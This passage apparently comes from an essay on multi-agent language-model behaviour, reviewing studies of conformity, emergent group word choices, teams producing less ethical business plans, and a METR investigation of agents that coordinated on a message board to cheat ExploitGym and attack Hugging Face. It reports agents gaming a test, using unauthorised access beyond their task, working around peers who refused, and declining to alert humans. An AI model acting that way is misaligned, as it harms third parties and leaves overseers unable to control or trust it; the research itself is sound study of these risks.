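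| 1 | 29.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 |

A single ally did not help the small and medium models, which mostly kept the wrong answer until its supporters were about to become a minority. The large models conformed less with each additional ally. De Marzo and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models followed the majority somewhat more than smaller ones from the same family. The two results are compatible if larger models know more facts but also respond more to other agents' opinions when a question has no factual answer.

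### Agreeing on a word

Agents rewarded for agreeing can also reach a result that none of them favoured at the start. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents choose simultaneously between two words, such as "her" and "his". Both agents gained points if they chose the same word and lost a smaller number if they didn't. Each agent then met another partner, remembering its last five encounters. The whole group nearly always came to agree on one word, although nobody had asked it to.

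Across four models and eleven pairs of words, an agent's first choice poorly predicted what a group of 24 would choose. Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference its members already had. This happens because a small individual preference produces a reliable majority in a large group, as a slight tendency to be right did among the 101 voters in the earlier example.

But groups also developed preferences when their members had none, and sometimes settled on the word that their members had initially liked less. When choosing between "her" and "his", individual agents had almost the same tendencies whichever of the four models they ran, yet groups running two of the models settled on "her" and groups running the other two settled on "his". Flint and colleagues compared these results with a standard model in which each agent's bias stays fixed. In that model, groups could exaggerate a preference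 but never create or reverse one. The language-model agents' preferences changed with what they remembered, so their reactions to one another could matter more than their initial preferences.

The size of the group mattered too. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay". As groups grew, their choices became more predictable, until every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This took only two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. (For the large groups, the researchers first measured how likely a model was to choose each word given every possible memory, and then simulated the agents from those probabilities.)

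This is better evidence about what a collective would value than about lost judgement. It is a poor example of the latter because an agent that gives up its first word when its partners use another is doing what its reward favours, just as a visitor to Britain drives on the left. Earlier we saw that a colony's decision procedure could favour plans no bee cared about. Here the procedure produced a preference that the members lacked, or even one opposite to theirs. Flint and colleagues point out that such a preference may be unrelated to whether the result conflicts with human values.

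### Work that nobody sees as a whole

In most real uses, agents produce something together, and each does part of the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. It used 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was unethical. In ten tasks, the team acted as consultants advising a business, and in the other two, as programmers building software.

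One client in Shen and colleagues' study was a bank that wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 recognised that the most profitable plan would be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances instead. A team running the same model proposed finding customers in poor neighbourhoods and giving them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

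Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Refusals, which receive a perfect ethics score and were more common among single agents, explained only about a fifth of this difference. The difference was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal. Another language model gave the scores, using a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the single agents' proposals more ethical.

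The teams behaved worse partly because they divided the work. In the software tasks, each agent solved its own part of the problem and none kept track of the ethical aim of the whole task. One task was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs low. An agent that only has to reduce the average cost per patient may do it well without considering the patients the system will miss. A consultant whose job is to search the web may never ask what the bank will do with the results.

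Some consultants did object, but the others ignored their emails or stopped writing to them. The agent that wrote the final proposal then heard mainly from those who were willing to go ahead. In an invented example, suppose that each agent would refuse a certain task 40 per cent of the time. A client who hires one agent gets a refusal four times in ten. A team of five that simply works around anyone who refuses will fail to deliver only if all five do, which happens about once in a hundred times. (Copies of one model will often refuse together, so the real difference would be smaller.)

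Conformity and division of labour can therefore produce the same bad decision in different ways. An agent that conforms has considered the question and might have answered it differently on its own, while an agent with a narrow job may never consider it and so has no answer for the group to override. Collecting opinions privately could help with conformity, but not if nobody has asked the web searcher about the loans. Asking one agent to consider the whole plan would be more useful, but Shen and colleagues found that just adding reviewers did not close the gap.

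Not every team behaved worse than a single agent. The gap between teams and single agents was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Models from other companies scored lower on ethics to begin with, and putting them in teams made less difference. Arranging a team as a hierarchy or as equals had little effect. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so the results show how teams can behave when the two conflict but don't measure how often teams behave that way.

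### The attack on Hugging Face

Shen and her colleagues assigned their agents to teams, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart formed a much larger group by themselves. The company had given each of them a task from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can break into software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked on the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

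ExploitGym required agents to use one particular weakness in each program, and its creators estimate that this was impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. Agents with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. Many of them looked for a way to cheat, found the board, and began to work together. They hoped to use data held by Hugging Face to learn how the test scored their work.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran the same experimental model, so the group resembled the self-sacrificing copies that Shulman predicted. However, nobody had selected these agents for loyalty to one another. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them soon took part.

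Many of the agents seem to have known that they shouldn't attack Hugging Face. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended task but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR examined between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found strong evidence that agents often recognised such behaviour as unintended. It found no agents that thought the attack was part of the task.

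This case is awkward for the view that a group must curb either its members' judgement or their freedom to act on it. The agents had concluded that the attack was outside their task, and each could have acted on that conclusion by doing nothing, but they joined anyway. Concluding that something is outside one's task is different from concluding that one should not do it. Some agents may have decided that joining was worthwhile overall, just as a driver who knows the speed limit may decide to break it. That explanation is less convincing for the agents who also questioned whether the attack was ethical.

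The figure of 90 per cent is also weak evidence of what an ordinary agent would do. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and those that found the board were often already trying to cheat, so the group had in effect selected members who were willing to break rules. Demanding communes also select their members, because they attract people who are willing to follow their rules.

### Giving up a task for the others

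Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test so that the rest could learn something. They ran experiments that could crash their own systems or end their work, and several did. Coordinators looked for volunteers among agents with little time left and appointed other agents as recruiters.

One agent at first agreed to take part because "We should obey collective", then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the information would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining time, but that fairness required it to go ahead. It seems to have decided to do so, though METR did not confirm that it did. In the cases METR quotes, agents pressed each other with arguments and appeals to duty, not threats.

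Many of these sacrifices were smaller than they sound. An agent that believed it had already disqualified itself had little to lose by helping, and one described its prospects as "maybe already near zero". But that agent still had a great deal of time left and had worried that it was giving up its chance. Agents could also weigh the risks and refuse. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment later estimated that running it might have a 20 per cent chance of ruining its own result, for very little gain, and cancelled it minutes before handing in its work.

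The agents corrected one another on some questions. After one suggested that a memory shortage was making their systems restart, others reported restarts without any shortage, and the group dropped the idea. But most of them had got the same belief about how ExploitGym checked for cheating from the same research paper, so they did not have different evidence to compare. OpenAI was not running that check, and much of their work was an attempt to get around it.

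Agents rarely objected to the attack itself. One decided that it was malicious and did not take part. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its unauthorised access. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that had thought about alerting a human, but none did. Some decided that it wasn't their job or could see no way to do it, and others reported a problem to the message board instead, as if the board were the proper authority.

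An objection was more effective when the group had a recognised way of making it. One agent considered emailing the owner of some private data to ask for access, and first asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan because the email would manipulate someone outside the test, and the first agent obeyed. The agents had invented vetoes mainly to avoid getting in one another's way, and did not always respect them. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. But a veto could apparently stop a particular plan for ethical reasons even while the agents continued to attack the company.

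The investigation behind these findings had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could cover and removed some details from their report. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the researchers used AI agents to analyse them. These analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as had about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The analysts made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. METR also could not rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled it. These problems affect claims about the studied agents' motives more than the counts of messages.

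### Why they helped one another

Shared interest explains much of the agents' behaviour. An AI analyst examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scoring or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. The categories overlap, and METR did not check them in detail, but the difference is large. An agent that learned how the test worked also lost nothing by telling the others.

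But shared interest does not explain why agents helped after they could no longer benefit. METR noticed no free-riding, although an agent could easily have worked on its own task while the others investigated the scoring. Some agents wrote that their work would help only the others, and one called this "altruistic". Like Simler's neighbours with the fence, each agent had reason to leave the work to others, but the agents did it anyway and showed little sign of competing for admiration.

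A reader of the forum post *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that the agents helped each other in order to get help back ("I scratch your back, you scratch my back"), since their training rewards them for completing their own tasks. That could explain much of the ordinary exchange of advice, but it fits the sacrifices badly, because an agent whose run is about to end can't benefit from a returned favour. METR found a few explicit trades, but they made up a very small part of the activity. Its analyst also counted reciprocity and concern for peers as one motive, so we can't tell from the figure of 21 which was more common.

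Training is a more promising explanation. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, though the investigation did not look into how. An agent that had learned to accept assignments from a colleague might accept one from a stranger on a message board. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 gave a direct assignment or division of labour as a reason. In a separate sample of 30, nine had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinator. Simon's docile people likewise accept some instructions they would do better to refuse.

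*When Models Identify as a Swarm* proposes that the agents also came to think of themselves as parts of one group. On this account, an agent begins to see itself as a member of a swarm when other agents treat it as one. It then defers to the others, copies them and puts the group first, and its messages encourage the next agent to do the same. The post draws on *The Artificial Self*, in which Douglas and colleagues found that a language model can identify with different things, such as the current conversation, the character it plays, the underlying program or a whole family of models. This identification is unstable. Talking to someone with a particular view of what AI systems are can change it, even when the conversation is about something else, and the change can affect what the model does.

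If that is right, agents might be much easier to unite than people. Identity fusion in the Libyan battalions seems to have depended on shared danger, while an agent might change its allegiance after reading a few messages. But the evidence from the attack is only a handful of phrases. Some agents wrote of a "swarm", others of a "collective", "peers" or "other agents", and an agent might pick up a word from the board without thinking differently about itself.

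The post suggests checking whether agents used more of this language over the days, and whether those who used it most were also the most willing to put the group first. A stronger test would give copies of one model the same impossible task and message board, but have half of them read messages from a "swarm" and the other half read messages from "other users". If both halves were equally willing to give up their own tasks, the name would probably not matter much.
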